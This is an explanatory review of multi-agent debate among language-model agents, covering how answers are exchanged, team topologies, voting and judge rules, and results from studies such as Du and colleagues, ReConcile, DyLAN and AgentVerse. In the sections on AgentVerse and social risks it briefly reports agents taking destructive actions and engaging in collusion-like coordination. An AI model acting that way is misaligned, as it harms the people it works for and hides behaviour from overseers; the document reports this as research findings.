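# Multi-round communication among LLM agents: how exchanged answers, criticism and refinement shape the final output

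## How one agent's answer reaches the others

In multi-round communication, several agents built on large language models (LLMs, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) answer the same question separately, read one another's answers, and answer again. After one or more such rounds, a fixed rule turns the last answers into a single output. Researchers usually call this multi-agent debate, although the agents need not take opposing sides. The field is young. In *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) reviewed 141 studies, 14 from 2023, 57 from 2024 and 70 from 2025. Much of this work concerns general knowledge and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Other studies apply debate to medicine, software, phishing and fake news.

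### Agents, prompts and initial answers

An agent is one instance of a language model with its own prompt. The prompt is all the text the model receives before it starts to write: standing instructions, the question, and anything else the designer inserts. *TodyComm* (Fan, Tognoli and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent as a base model paired with a role. *Multi-Agent Collaboration Mechanisms* (Tran, Dao and colleagues, 2025) notes that an agent may also have tools, such as a calculator or a Python interpreter.

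In almost all of these systems, agents communicate only through text in their prompts. For agent A to influence agent B, a program has to copy A's text, called a peer response, into B's prompt and run B's model again. Motger and colleagues counted 151 distinct debate designs in their 141 studies. Agents exchange ordinary language in 99.3% of these designs, and only one proposal has them exchange vectors of numbers instead.

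Many teams consist of copies of one model with one prompt, and these copies can disagree because of sampling. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each position it computes a probability for every candidate. A setting called temperature controls how the program chooses among them. At temperature zero it always takes the most probable token, so identical copies with identical prompts write identical answers. At higher temperatures it draws at random, likelier tokens more often, so two copies can follow different lines of reasoning. In *A Dynamic LLM-Powered Agent Network for Task-Oriented Agent Collaboration*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave their mathematics agents the same prompt. They set the temperature at 0.2 or 1.0, depending on the prompt style, because at zero the agents would have had no differing answers to exchange. Designers can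 also create variety by giving agents different roles or different underlying models, but in 81.5% of the designs that Motger and colleagues reviewed, all agents in a debate run on the same model.

Initial answers are the ones agents give before reading anyone else's. A round is a step in which every active agent reads earlier responses and answers again. Papers count rounds differently. Fan and colleagues number the initial answers as round 1, whereas *When Debate Helps* (2026) labels them R0. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) labels them "Round 1" in its illustrations, but describes a round of debate as beginning after those answers exist. A "two-round debate" can therefore mean one exchange or two, and readers comparing results across papers must check which.

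### The layered picture

DyLAN, a system by Liu and colleagues, represents a conversation as a layered network. Each layer is a time step, and each node is one agent at that step, so an agent that answers four times appears as four nodes. An edge from a node at step t − 1 to a node at step t means that the earlier node's response goes into the later node's prompt. If four agents each read all four responses from the previous step, including their own, there are 16 edges between neighbouring layers.

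Liu and colleagues write a single step as m̂ = f(M, v), where M is the set of messages arriving at node v and m̂ is the new response that v produces. For a language-model agent, f pastes the question and the incoming messages into a template, sends the result to the model, and keeps what the model writes. A node can also be a tool, such as a code interpreter, in which case f filters out whatever the tool cannot process. They call the procedure forward message passing because responses travel only from earlier steps to later ones.

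In DyLAN, the nodes in the first layer receive the question and produce initial answers. The second layer receives the question together with those answers, the third layer receives the second layer's responses, and so on until the agents agree sufficiently or the run reaches its limit. On reasoning questions, a run has at most four time steps, one for the initial answers and up to three for exchanges. For questions with a definite answer, the output is the most frequent answer in the last layer.

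DyLAN keeps only the latest responses in the prompt, because a long history would exceed the model's context window. A good argument from step 1 therefore reaches step 4 only if an agent repeats it at steps 2 and 3. DyLAN also shuffles the peer responses before inserting them, because models may favour a response for its position in the list.

The template is short. For school mathematics, Du and colleagues' update prompt gives the agent the other agents' solutions, asks it to use them as additional information, restates the problem, and sets a format for the final number. The multiple-choice version in DyLAN also tells the agent to examine its own solution and its peers' solutions step by step, and to keep in mind that all of them might be wrong.

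### A worked example

Du and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a word problem and two copies of ChatGPT. The task is to find the total number of gems in a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. There are 175 − 35 = 140 rubies and 2 × 140 = 280 emeralds, so the total is 175 + 140 + 280 = 595.

Agent 2 reasons this way and initially answers 595. Agent 1 goes wrong from the start. It calls the number of rubies x, sets the number of emeralds at 2(x − 35), and gets a total of 3x + 105. It then treats x as unknown, although the problem gives enough information to calculate it. After trying a few values, it chooses x = 40 without good reason and answers 225.

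In the first exchange, each agent receives the other's solution. Agent 1 now gives the number of rubies as 140, "as the second agent found", but repeats part of its old mistake when it computes the emeralds as 2 × 140 − 35 = 245. Its total is therefore 175 + 140 + 245 = 560, while Agent 2 stays with 595. After one more exchange, Agent 1 also answers 595.

Agent 1's answer changed from 225 to 560 to 595, which shows how a peer's response can supply part of a solution. The intermediate answer is the most informative because neither agent had proposed 560 before. Agent 1 reached it by combining its peer's figure for the rubies with its own faulty rule for the emeralds. In its final message, Agent 1 agrees with the peer's solution of 140 rubies and 595 gems but shows no new calculation. It might have checked the peer's arithmetic, or it might have deferred to an answer that the peer had now stated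 twice. The example also does not show whether Agent 1 needed a peer, since rechecking its own work might have exposed the error too. Voting on the initial answers would not have settled this case, because they were split one to one.

### What an agent does with a peer response

In the treasure-chest case, both agents had the same task of producing an updated answer, but other designs divide the work. Liu and colleagues list four kinds of response an agent may give to what it reads: criticism, advice, refinement and quality review. DyLAN's prompts include a concrete version of each.

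- **Criticism** says what is wrong. A "Code Reflector" reads several versions of a Python function and explains whether and why they fail.
- **Advice** proposes what to do next. In a simulated online shop, an "Instruction Analyst" compares the products on offer with the customer's request and recommends the next click, which other agents then read as a suggestion.
- **Refinement** produces a new version. The agents that write code receive earlier attempts and must complete the function by correcting them.
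- **Quality review** grades the work. A "Quality Manager" comments on correctness, efficiency and readability, while a "Ranker" picks the best two solutions.

Criticism and refinement can overlap. A "Debugger" in the same collection of roles both identifies a bug and repairs it. The prompt and the role determine which kind of response an agent is asked for, and the timing can matter too. On programming tasks, DyLAN uses four agents that write code and four that review it. The writers act at time steps 1, 3, 4 and 6 and the reviewers at steps 2 and 5, so criticism and refinement happen in different layers. On multiple-choice questions, by contrast, one prompt asks each agent to weigh its peers' reasoning and revise its own answer in a single response.

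One of DyLAN's code reviewers is a syntax checker that runs the code through an interpreter and uses no language model. Unlike a peer's opinion, its report brings in a fact from outside the models. Such checks are rare in the wider literature. Motger and colleagues found an agent with a verifying role in only 6.0% of designs, compared with 38.4% for a judge and 21.9% for a summariser.

An agent asked to criticize its peers' responses may ignore them or simply adopt the answer that most of them give. Adopting the majority answer this way is conformity, and it can look just like successful persuasion because in both cases the agent's answer changes to match its peers'.

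### Who reads whom

Designers choose which agents read each other's answers. The usual arrangement is a fully connected team, in which every agent reads every other agent's answers. Motger and colleagues found it in 72.2% of the designs they reviewed, though that figure includes debates between just two agents, where there is hardly any alternative.

In a sparse team, each agent reads only some of its peers' answers. *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology* (2024) measures sparsity by density, the number of edges divided by the largest number possible. An edge joins two agents who can read each other's answers from the previous round. With N agents and E edges, the density is D = 2E / (N(N − 1)). Six fully connected agents have 15 edges and a density of 1. If the six form a circle and each reads only its two neighbours' answers, there are 6 edges and the density falls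 to 0.4. The program then copies 12 peer responses into prompts each round instead of 30. However, a correct answer that only one agent holds takes three rounds to reach the far side of the circle, and each agent on the way has to pass it on.

In a centralised team, agents send their responses to one central agent, which coordinates them or writes the final decision. The other agents need not read one another's responses. Tran and colleagues point out that this structure is simple to design but fragile, because the whole system can fail if the central agent does. Designers also use chains, in which each agent builds on its predecessor's work and may inherit its mistakes.

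In 88.7% of reviewed designs, each agent reads the same peers in every round, whereas DyLAN and TodyComm change who reads whom between rounds. Several groups now train a program to choose these connections. *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026) questions whether such methods have a clear advantage over assigning peers at random.

The order in which agents speak also affects whose answers they can read. *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (2025) describes three schedules from ChatEval, a system in which agents debate the quality of a text. In the first, agents speak one by one, and each reads what earlier speakers have said. In the second, they speak simultaneously, which removes the effect of speaking order. The third is also simultaneous, but an extra model summarises each round for everyone. When agents speak in turn, messages travel within a round, so the exchange no longer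 fits DyLAN's layers, and only the first speaker gives an independent answer. Fan and colleagues also use edges within a round, and they forbid loops because an agent can run only after every agent it reads has finished.

Most designs (86.1%) pass responses on word for word, and 10.6% shorten them first. Du and colleagues summarized responses for larger teams because the full versions no longer fit in the prompt.

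### From many responses to one output

The readout is the rule that turns the last round's responses into one output. Majority vote takes the most frequent answer. If five agents answer A, A, B, A and C, the output is A. Among the 97 designs for which Motger and colleagues could identify a rule, 46.4% use majority vote. The main alternatives are these:

- A weighted vote counts some answers more heavily, for example those of agents that report high confidence.
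- Under a consensus rule the agents continue until all agree or they reach a maximum number of rounds.
- A judge, usually a separate agent, reads the debate and decides.
- Under a scoring rule agents grade the candidate answers, and the best total wins.
- Averaging takes the mean when the answers are numbers.
- In a synthesis, an agent reads the responses and writes a new, combined one.

Voting works only where a program can check whether two answers are the same. That is easy with a letter or a number but difficult with a biography or code. For this reason, Du and colleagues left majority vote out of their comparison on biographies. For code, DyLAN measures the overlap between texts to determine whether agents agree, and draws its output at random from the top five candidates that pass the team's own tests.

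An output taken from the last round also depends on which answers survived the earlier rounds. *When Debate Helps* reports that further rounds can make the majority more stable while removing minority answers, some of which were correct. If the only agent with the right answer abandons it, a rule applied only to the final responses cannot be relied on to recover it.

### Exchange, or just more attempts?

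A debate among five agents with one exchange produces ten answers. The first five are independent samples, and a majority vote over them would already give an output. This procedure is called self-consistency when the samples come from one model. The other five answers are revisions, which a model can also produce without peers. In self-refinement, it revises its earlier answer using only its own feedback. Debate thus combines two methods that each need less computation. Du and colleagues likewise described it as a combination of reflection and multi-agent generation.

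*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) classifies systems by what each call to the model reads. In a "more samples" system, a fixed rule combines separate answers. In a "more thinking" system, there is a single line of work, and later calls read only their own earlier output. In a "more agents" system, at least one call can read output from a different line of work. By this definition, a system in which a model reads five samples and writes a synthesis is a communicating system, even if the five samples never influenced one another. The classification also explains why comparing a debate with a single answer reveals little about communication, since the debate also had more samples and more thinking.

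Researchers disagree about how much debate helps without those two advantages. Du and colleagues compared debate with both voting and reflection on arithmetic, school mathematics and chess, using GPT-3.5 in 2023, and debate did better than either. More recently, *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) found no gain over reflection when it tested teams of five agents on 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a demanding multiple-choice benchmark. A majority vote over the initial answers was right 76.22% of the time. Accuracy was 77.35% both when agents reconsidered their own answers and when they instead read their peers' full reasoning, but reading peers' reasoning used 57% more text.

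Theoretical results also differ on whether debate improves accuracy. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) compares two mathematical accounts from 2025. Hu and colleagues model debate as inference about hidden concepts behind a question, and prove that under certain conditions its result can beat the initial majority vote. Choi and colleagues model agents that adjust their beliefs after seeing one another's answers. In their model, if the agents are symmetric, a round of debate can change how closely their answers agree but not the expected share of correct answers. The two results rest on different assumptions, so both can be valid. Finding out which one describes real language models requires testing whether reading peers' answers adds anything to sampling several answers and revising them.

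## The case that agents correct one another's errors

Researchers who credit the exchange itself for better answers start from the fact that separate attempts at a question often go wrong in different places. Du and colleagues compare debate to checking one's work in an exam. A student who needs the area of a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5 might notice the right angle and calculate ½ × 3 × 4 = 6, then estimate an angle with the law of cosines and calculate the area again. If the results match, the student can be more confident in the answer. If they differ, the student learns that at least one calculation is wrong, which a single attempt would not have shown, and comparing the two may reveal where the error is.

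A majority vote also uses several attempts, but it only counts the answers. An agent that reads its peers' reasoning can look for the step where two solutions diverge. The group can then adopt a correct minority answer, or combine parts of several wrong solutions into a correct one. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) reports that researchers mainly attribute the gains of multi-agent systems to the agents' differing perspectives and the feedback they give one another. Tillmann adds that both are much harder to measure than computing power, for example.

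The argument holds only if the agents make different errors. Three copies of a model may make different arithmetic mistakes, but if the model learned something false in training, all three will probably repeat it.

### Three copies of ChatGPT

Du and colleagues published the founding study in 2023. They had three agents, all running the same version of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, debate for two rounds. Three of the six tasks tested reasoning: evaluating expressions such as 12 + 15 × 21 + 0 − 3 × 27, solving grade-school word problems from the GSM8K collection, and choosing a good chess move, which a chess program scored. The other three tested factual accuracy: writing short biographies of computer scientists, answering multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, and naming a legal chess move. The reflection column shows results for one agent refining its own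 answers.

| Task | One agent | One agent, reflection | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (%) | 67.0 ± 4.7 | 72.1 ± 4.5 | 69.0 ± 4.6 | 81.8 ± 2.3 |
| Grade-school maths (%) | 77.0 ± 4.2 | 75.0 ± 4.3 | 81.0 ± 3.9 | 85.0 ± 3.5 |
| Chess move (score) | 91.4 ± 10.6 | 102.1 ± 11.9 | 102.2 ± 6.2 | 122.9 ± 7.6 |
| Biographies (%) | 66.0 ± 2.2 | 68.3 ± 2.9 | not run | 73.8 ± 2.3 |
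| MMLU (%) | 63.9 ± 4.8 | 57.7 ± 5.0 | not run | 71.1 ± 4.6 |
| Legal chess move (%) | 29.3 ± 2.6 | 38.8 ± 2.9 | not run | 45.2 ± 2.9 |

Debate scored highest on every task, but arithmetic, GSM8K and MMLU had only 100 questions each. The ±4.7 reported for the single agent's arithmetic score matches one standard error for a sample of that size, and a 95% interval would be about twice as wide. Debate's 12.8-point lead over majority voting in arithmetic is large by that standard. Its lead on GSM8K's grade-school maths problems is four points, or four questions, which chance could easily produce.

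Some of the best evidence that agents correct one another's errors comes from MMLU, where reflection lowered the score from 63.9 to 57.7 and debate raised it to 71.1. Agents reconsidered their answers in both conditions, but only in debate did they see other agents' answers. However, Du and colleagues ran no vote on MMLU, although its multiple-choice answers are easy to count, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from simply having three agents.

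Critics also pointed out that the vote in these experiments used three answers, while the debate used three initial answers and three more in every round. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) reran the GSM8K experiment in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* and counted nine responses after two rounds of debate. They found that voting scored higher than debate when both used the same number of responses.

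The scores in the 2023 table are out of date, and only the difference between its columns is still of interest. Huang and colleagues reported that by August 2023, GPT-4 solved 95.5% of a sample of 200 GSM8K problems in a single attempt, well above the 85% that three debating copies of GPT-3.5 had reached. Some newer models also change their answers less often. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found that a version of the small open model Qwen3-8B that reasons at length before answering changed its answers only 2.2–6.1% of the time, far less often than non-reasoning models of similar size.

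### From wrong answers to a right one

Du and colleagues also found debates in which every agent began with a wrong answer but the group ended with the right one. A vote over the initial answers could not have produced the right answer, because none of them was right.

One of their examples pairs ChatGPT with Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. Carla is downloading a 200 GB file at 2 GB per minute. At 40%, her computer restarts, which takes 20 minutes, and she has to start the download over. The correct total is 160 minutes: 40 for the lost part, 20 for the restart and 100 for the full file. ChatGPT initially counted only the remaining 120 GB after the restart and answered 120 minutes. Bard correctly calculated that the whole file takes 100 minutes, but then subtracted 40 from 200 as if 40% were 40 GB, left out the time already lost, and answered 100.

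After reading Bard's solution, ChatGPT kept its 40 minutes for the lost part, changed the second download from 60 minutes to 100, and reached the correct total of 160. Bard's answer was wrong but included the step ChatGPT had missed. As in the treasure-chest debate, though, ChatGPT might have found the mistake by rereading the question. On the 20 problems that Du and colleagues gave this pair, Bard alone solved 11, ChatGPT alone solved 14, and the debate solved 17, which is encouraging but only three more than ChatGPT alone.

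Du and colleagues also found that copies of a model tended to give different answers where the model was uncertain, even though the agents reported high confidence in everything when asked. In debate, these copies quickly moved to a shared answer that was more accurate, though not always correct. When all copies had given the same answer, it was very hard to persuade one of them to change it. This resistance is useful when the shared answer is right, but when it is wrong, debate is unlikely to correct it because no copy offers a different answer.

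### How readily agents give way

An agent that immediately accepts its peers' answer has not compared it with its own. Du and colleagues found the agents rather "agreeable", and suggested that training on instructions and human preferences might be the cause. They then varied the update prompt, asking agents either to write a new response "based off the opinion of other agents" or to use those opinions "as additional advice". The second wording gave more weight to the agent's own solution.

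With the second wording, agents changed their answers less readily, took longer to agree, and gave better final answers. This fits the claim that the improvement comes from comparing solutions, since agents that keep their solutions for another round leave more alternatives to compare. On arithmetic, with three agents, accuracy rose with each additional round up to four and then levelled off. In long debates, the agents tended to focus only on the most recent responses, and when a group settled on a wrong answer, its members confidently affirmed it.

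Du and colleagues also tried to make the copies more varied by telling them to act as a professor, a doctor and a mathematician. The MMLU score rose from 71.1 to 74.2, a difference of about three questions. In *Breaking Mental Set to Improve Reasoning through Diverse Multi-Agent Debate*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue that personas like these often leave the agents reasoning in the same way, and propose giving each agent a different reasoning method instead.

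### Opposing sides and a judge

Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, used debate to address what they call degeneration of thought, in which a model that has become confident in an answer produces no new ideas when it reflects, even if the answer is wrong. An affirmative debater answers first. A negative debater is told that it disagrees and must give its own reasons and answer. After each round, a judge decides whether the debate has produced a solution. If it has not, the debaters continue, and after at most three rounds the judge extracts an answer from the whole transcript.

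They tested the design on 200 arithmetic puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a circle rolls once around a second circle that is three times as wide, and the solver has to say how many times it turns. The correct answer is four, because the centre of the rolling circle travels a path four times as long as that circle's circumference. The ratio of the circumferences suggests three, which is the answer that step-by-step reasoning and self-reflection both gave. The negative debater pointed out the extra turn.

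GPT-3.5 alone solved 26.0% of the puzzles, compared with 27.5% with self-reflection, 29.5% with a majority vote and 37.0% with debate. GPT-4 alone solved 51.0%. Human raters gave GPT-3.5's translations of Chinese sentences with ambiguous words 3.14 out of 5, compared with 3.43 after self-reflection and 3.78 after debate. For both tasks, Liang and colleagues chose questions on which the first idea is usually wrong, which gives an agent told to oppose that idea an advantage it would not have on ordinary questions.

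Some disagreement helped, but telling the debaters to disagree on every point did not give the best translations. Most debates needed a single round, and forcing them to continue lowered the quality. The human rating also fell with more debaters, from 3.69 with two to 3.58 with three and 3.49 with four. Liang and colleagues attribute this to longer transcripts, saying the models forgot what other debaters had written. Du and colleagues had found that more agents raised accuracy in arithmetic, but they had shortened the responses for their larger teams.

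The judge may also be biased. When GPT-4 judged debates between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 won 120 to 77 on the affirmative side and 136 to 52 on the negative. Liang and colleagues conclude that a judge favours the debater that runs on its own model, but GPT-4 was also the better translator, so these counts cannot separate favouritism from good judgement.

### Different models at one table

If copies of a model share their misconceptions, one remedy is to use different models. *ReConcile* (Chen, Saha and Bansal, 2023) puts ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2 in one discussion. Each model first gives an answer, an explanation and a confidence between 0 and 1. In each of up to three further rounds, every model reads all of these, grouped by answer, and responds again. The prompt also contains a few solved examples in which a human explanation had corrected another model's mistake, to show what kind of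 explanation changes that model's answer. The discussion ends early if all three models agree.

The program chooses the final answer by weighted vote. For each answer *a*, it adds up f(pᵢ) over the agents that gave *a*, where pᵢ is agent i's confidence, and picks the answer with the largest sum. Because models tend to output high confidence scores, f spreads the scores out: a confidence of 1 counts as 1.0, from 0.9 up to 1 as 0.8, from 0.8 up to 0.9 as 0.5, between 0.6 and 0.8 as 0.3, and anything lower as 0.1. One agent with confidence 0.95 therefore outvotes two agents with 0.75, by 0.8 to 0.6.

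ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2 answered 100 questions from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several unstated steps. A vote over their initial answers was right 74.3% of the time. The vote's accuracy rose to 77.0% after one round of discussion and 79.0% after two, then fell slightly to 78.7% after three. Each model's own accuracy also rose, from 71.0% to 77.0% for ChatGPT, from 71.7% to 76.7% for Bard and from 73.7% to 77.0% for Claude 2. The vote's improvement is better evidence that discussion helps than a comparison with a single answer would be, because the baseline already combines answers from all three models.

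Chen, Saha and Bansal then removed one component at a time. Accuracy on StrategyQA fell from 79.0% to 77.7% without the confidence scores and to 74.5% without the convincing examples. Replacing the three models with three copies of ChatGPT lowered it most, to 72.2%. Discussion among copies of one model therefore did no better than a plain vote over nine ChatGPT answers, which reached 74.7%.

The advantage varied by task. On questions about dates, the mixed team scored 86.7% and the same nine-answer vote scored 70.3%, but in grade-school maths they were about level, at 85.3% and 85.7%. The choice of model for the vote partly explains the large gap on dates. The vote used ChatGPT, which scored only 67.7% on those questions by itself, while Claude 2 scored 78.7%, so a vote over Claude 2's answers would have been a harder test.

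### Reviewers, helpers and saboteurs

Agents can also share the work unequally. In *AgentVerse*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2023) built a system in which one agent describes the experts a task needs and other agents take on those roles. For mathematics and software, one of them proposes a solution as the solver. The rest review it, and the solver revises until the reviewers agree or the rounds run out. For consulting tasks, all the agents contribute on equal terms and the system merges their proposals.

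Groups did not always beat a single agent in the same system. With GPT-4, a group solved 89.0% of Python problems at the first attempt, compared with 87.2% for a single agent. On a mathematics test, groups did slightly worse than a single agent, scoring 95.2% compared with 96.0% with GPT-4, and 80.8% compared with 82.4% with GPT-3.5. Chen, Su and colleagues found that in about 10% of GPT-3.5's errors on that test, an agent started with the correct answer and gave it up after mistaken criticism from another agent. They did not see this with GPT-4. Correction between agents therefore depends on whether the agent receiving criticism can tell good criticism from bad.

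They also catalogued how groups behaved when using tools or playing the building game Minecraft:

- **Volunteer behaviour.** Agents offer help to their peers. According to the survey *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (2024), they may give away spare time or materials.
- **Conformity behaviour.** An agent that has strayed from the common goal returns to it after criticism from others.
- **Destructive behaviour.** Agents occasionally take actions with harmful results.

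"Conformity" here means a useful correction towards the group's goal, not simply siding with the majority. The more recent *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, from Microsoft Research, treats conformity as a danger. It reports that conformity and collusion-like coordination arise frequently in groups of agents, across repeated trials and many kinds of interaction.

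### Roles against repetition

Most of these studies compared a group with roles to a single agent or to a small vote. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, November 2026) compared adding roles with two simpler ways of using more computation, a larger model and repeated answers. Each of the 300 real-world claims came with a fixed packet of evidence, so no method could gain by searching for more. The possible verdicts were that the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, is conflicting, or is insufficient.

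In their role-based procedure, the Tribunal, an advocate and a challenger separately propose findings for or against the claim, with quotations. A program checks that the quotations exist. An auditor then reads each quotation without knowing what it is supposed to prove. Finally, the program bases its verdict on the findings that the auditor and proposer agree on, or abstains if there are none.

With the open model Qwen 3.5 9B, a single judge was right on 186 claims, a vote of five readings by the same model on 196, and the Tribunal on 164. The vote and the Tribunal used similar amounts of text. The Tribunal's accuracy was lower than the vote's, with a 95% interval for the difference of 5.3 to 16.0 percentage points. The Tribunal's verdicts were about as reliable as the judge's, with 78% correct compared with 75%. But the Tribunal abstained on 132 claims, including 63 that the judge got right.

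The larger, 27-billion-parameter version did no better as a single judge. It was right on only 156 claims because it more often declared the evidence insufficient. For example, one claim named two men who had received eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence included the jail sentence but not the men's names, and the smaller model accepted it as sufficient while the larger one did not. This result is weak evidence about larger models in general, because Pavlíček and colleagues developed their prompts with the smaller model and switched off extended reasoning throughout.

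In the Tribunal, the challenger never reads the advocate's findings, and no agent revises an answer after reading a peer's. The study therefore tests whether dividing a task into roles helps, but leaves open whether agents improve by arguing. It also bears on whether different models make different errors. Pavlíček and colleagues measured how much two judges' errors overlap, on a scale where 0 is the overlap expected from their accuracies alone and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same claims. The larger Qwen model and Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 0.78, while the two sizes of Qwen scored only 0.52. Choosing models from different companies, as ReConcile did in 2023, therefore does not guarantee independent mistakes.

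A second opinion helped more when its errors differed from the judge's. Pavlíček and colleagues replaced a judge's verdict with the Tribunal's whenever the Tribunal reached one. The larger judge's biggest gain, 30 more correct verdicts, came from the Tribunal whose errors least resembled its own. In that Tribunal, the larger model proposed and the smaller model audited. The gain brought the larger judge to 186 correct verdicts, the same number the smaller judge had reached alone.

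## The case for choosing which agents and messages go on to the next round

When every agent reads every response, both mistakes and corrections spread. In AgentVerse, mistaken criticism sometimes led GPT-3.5 agents to give up correct answers. Some researchers conclude that exchange works only if a program filters out weak contributions between rounds, by dropping an agent, cutting a link between two agents or withholding a message.

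Liu and colleagues compare their system, DyLAN, to a medical consultation in which some doctors leave once it is clear that the case is outside their field. DyLAN selects a team of agents through a trial run, then uses a ranking model to drop the weaker members while the team works.

### Dropping agents during a run

In Liu and colleagues' system, four agents first answer an exam question independently. If they disagree, they read one another's responses and answer again. If they still disagree, the program makes an extra call to the language model as a ranker, giving it the question and the four responses and instructing it to pick the best two. Only the agents that wrote those two responses continue. The researchers kept two because that is the smallest number that can still exchange messages.

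The ranker has no answer key and runs on the same model as the agents. If it ranks two wrong solutions above the correct one, the correct one is lost, because agents read only the responses from the previous step. Liu and colleagues also tried three ranking methods that compare responses in pairs. These needed more calls and did no better on MMLU, scoring 70.1–70.3% compared with 70.5%.

The program also checks for agreement and stops once more than two thirds of the active agents give the same answer. That means three agents out of four, or both agents after the ranker has cut the team to two. On programming tasks, it cannot stop before the third time step, so that the reviewers get a turn.

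### Where the two-thirds rule comes from

Liu and colleagues took the threshold from research on Byzantine faults, in which a computer in a network fails in an arbitrary way and may even send false messages. Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, describe a service that runs as n copies, or replicas, on separate machines. If up to f replicas may be faulty, the service needs at least 3f + 1 in total. The argument has three steps:

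1. The f faulty replicas may never reply, so the system must be able to proceed after n − f replies.
2. The silent replicas may merely be slow. In that case, all f faulty ones could be among those that replied.
3. That leaves n − 2f correct replies, which must outnumber the f faulty ones. So n − 2f > f, which means n > 3f.

To tolerate one fault, the service therefore needs four replicas. DyLAN likewise uses four agents, so that one can differ while three agree.

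The analogy is loose because Castro and Liskov require deterministic replicas that start in the same state. Healthy replicas therefore always produce the same result, and a differing reply indicates a fault. Agents that sample their answers can differ without any fault, and three that agree can all be wrong. The proof also assumes a known maximum number of faults, but nobody knows in advance how many agents will get a question wrong. *Can AI Agents Agree?*, a 2026 study, states that it is unclear how the classical guarantees apply to agents driven by prompts and sampling. In its experiments, agents only had to agree on a number, and none had a stake in which one, yet a single disruptive agent was enough to make consensus collapse.

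Of the proof's assumptions, independent failure fits language models worst. Castro and Liskov recommend that each machine run different software under a different administrator to justify this assumption when attackers are present. Four copies of GPT-3.5 are not independent in this way. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined sets of 50 GPT-4.1 answers to graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark. In 77% of the sets, at least 80% of the answers matched, which would have satisfied DyLAN's rule. The shared answer was wrong in 48% of those sets.

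Using different models only partly reduces this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often agree even when both are wrong, and that this is more common among more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4%. A two-thirds majority can therefore be a sensible point to stop collecting answers, but it does not provide the Byzantine guarantee.

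### Choosing the team in a trial run

For general-knowledge questions, DyLAN starts with seven candidate agents whose prompts describe them as a mathematician, programmer, lawyer, historian, economist, psychologist and doctor. In a trial run, each agent follows an extra instruction in its prompt to score the previous solutions from 1 to 5. The program divides each agent's scores by their sum, so they add up to 1. The result, w(t−1,i,j), is the share that agent j at step t gives to agent i's response at step t − 1.

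Credit then flows backwards from the end of the run. On reasoning questions, the agents that gave the agreed answer in the last layer split one unit of credit equally. On programming tasks, agents whose final code has no syntax errors split it. For earlier layers, the program calculates

I(t−1,i) = Σⱼ I(t,j) × w(t−1,i,j).

An agent's response earns credit from each later agent that rated it, in proportion to the rating and to the later agent's own credit. The credit in each layer adds up to 1. An agent's importance score is the sum of its credit over all layers, and the highest-scoring agents form the team.

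Suppose agents A, B and C give initial answers and then go through two rounds of exchange, which makes three time steps. At step 3 they all give the same answer, so each receives 1/3. Their ratings (invented for this example) were as follows:

| Rater | Responses rated | Scores for A, B, C | Shares for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at step 3 | Step 2 | 5, 3, 2 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
| B at step 3 | Step 2 | 4, 4, 2 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 |
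| C at step 3 | Step 2 | 3, 5, 2 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 |
| A at step 2 | Step 1 | 5, 4, 1 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 |
| B at step 2 | Step 1 | 4, 5, 1 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 |
| C at step 2 | Step 1 | 2, 3, 5 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 |

At step 2, A's credit is (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3)/3 = 0.4. The same calculation gives 0.4 for B and 0.2 for C. These figures become the weights for step 1:

- A: 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.40
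- B: 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.42
- C: 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18

Over the three steps, A scores 0.33 + 0.40 + 0.40 = 1.13, B scores 1.15 and C scores 0.71, so a team of two would consist of A and B. C gave half of its points to its own first answer, but this raised its score only slightly because C's later response had earned little credit. A plain average of the three ratings would have given C 0.23 for step 1 instead of 0.18.

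The method needs no answer key, but it measures how highly agents rate one another, so an agent that talks the team into a wrong answer also earns credit. Liu and colleagues therefore compared the scores with Shapley values, a standard measure of contribution that averages how much accuracy changes when an agent joins each possible subset of the others. Computing Shapley values requires correct answers and many more runs.

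When at least one agent's role matched the subject, the importance scores were closer to the Shapley values than equal scores for all agents were, with a KL divergence (zero for identical distributions) of 0.00023 compared with 0.00036. When no role matched, the importance scores did slightly worse than equal scores, at 0.00035 compared with 0.00033. All of these distances are tiny, which means the agents contributed almost equally and there was little difference between them to detect.

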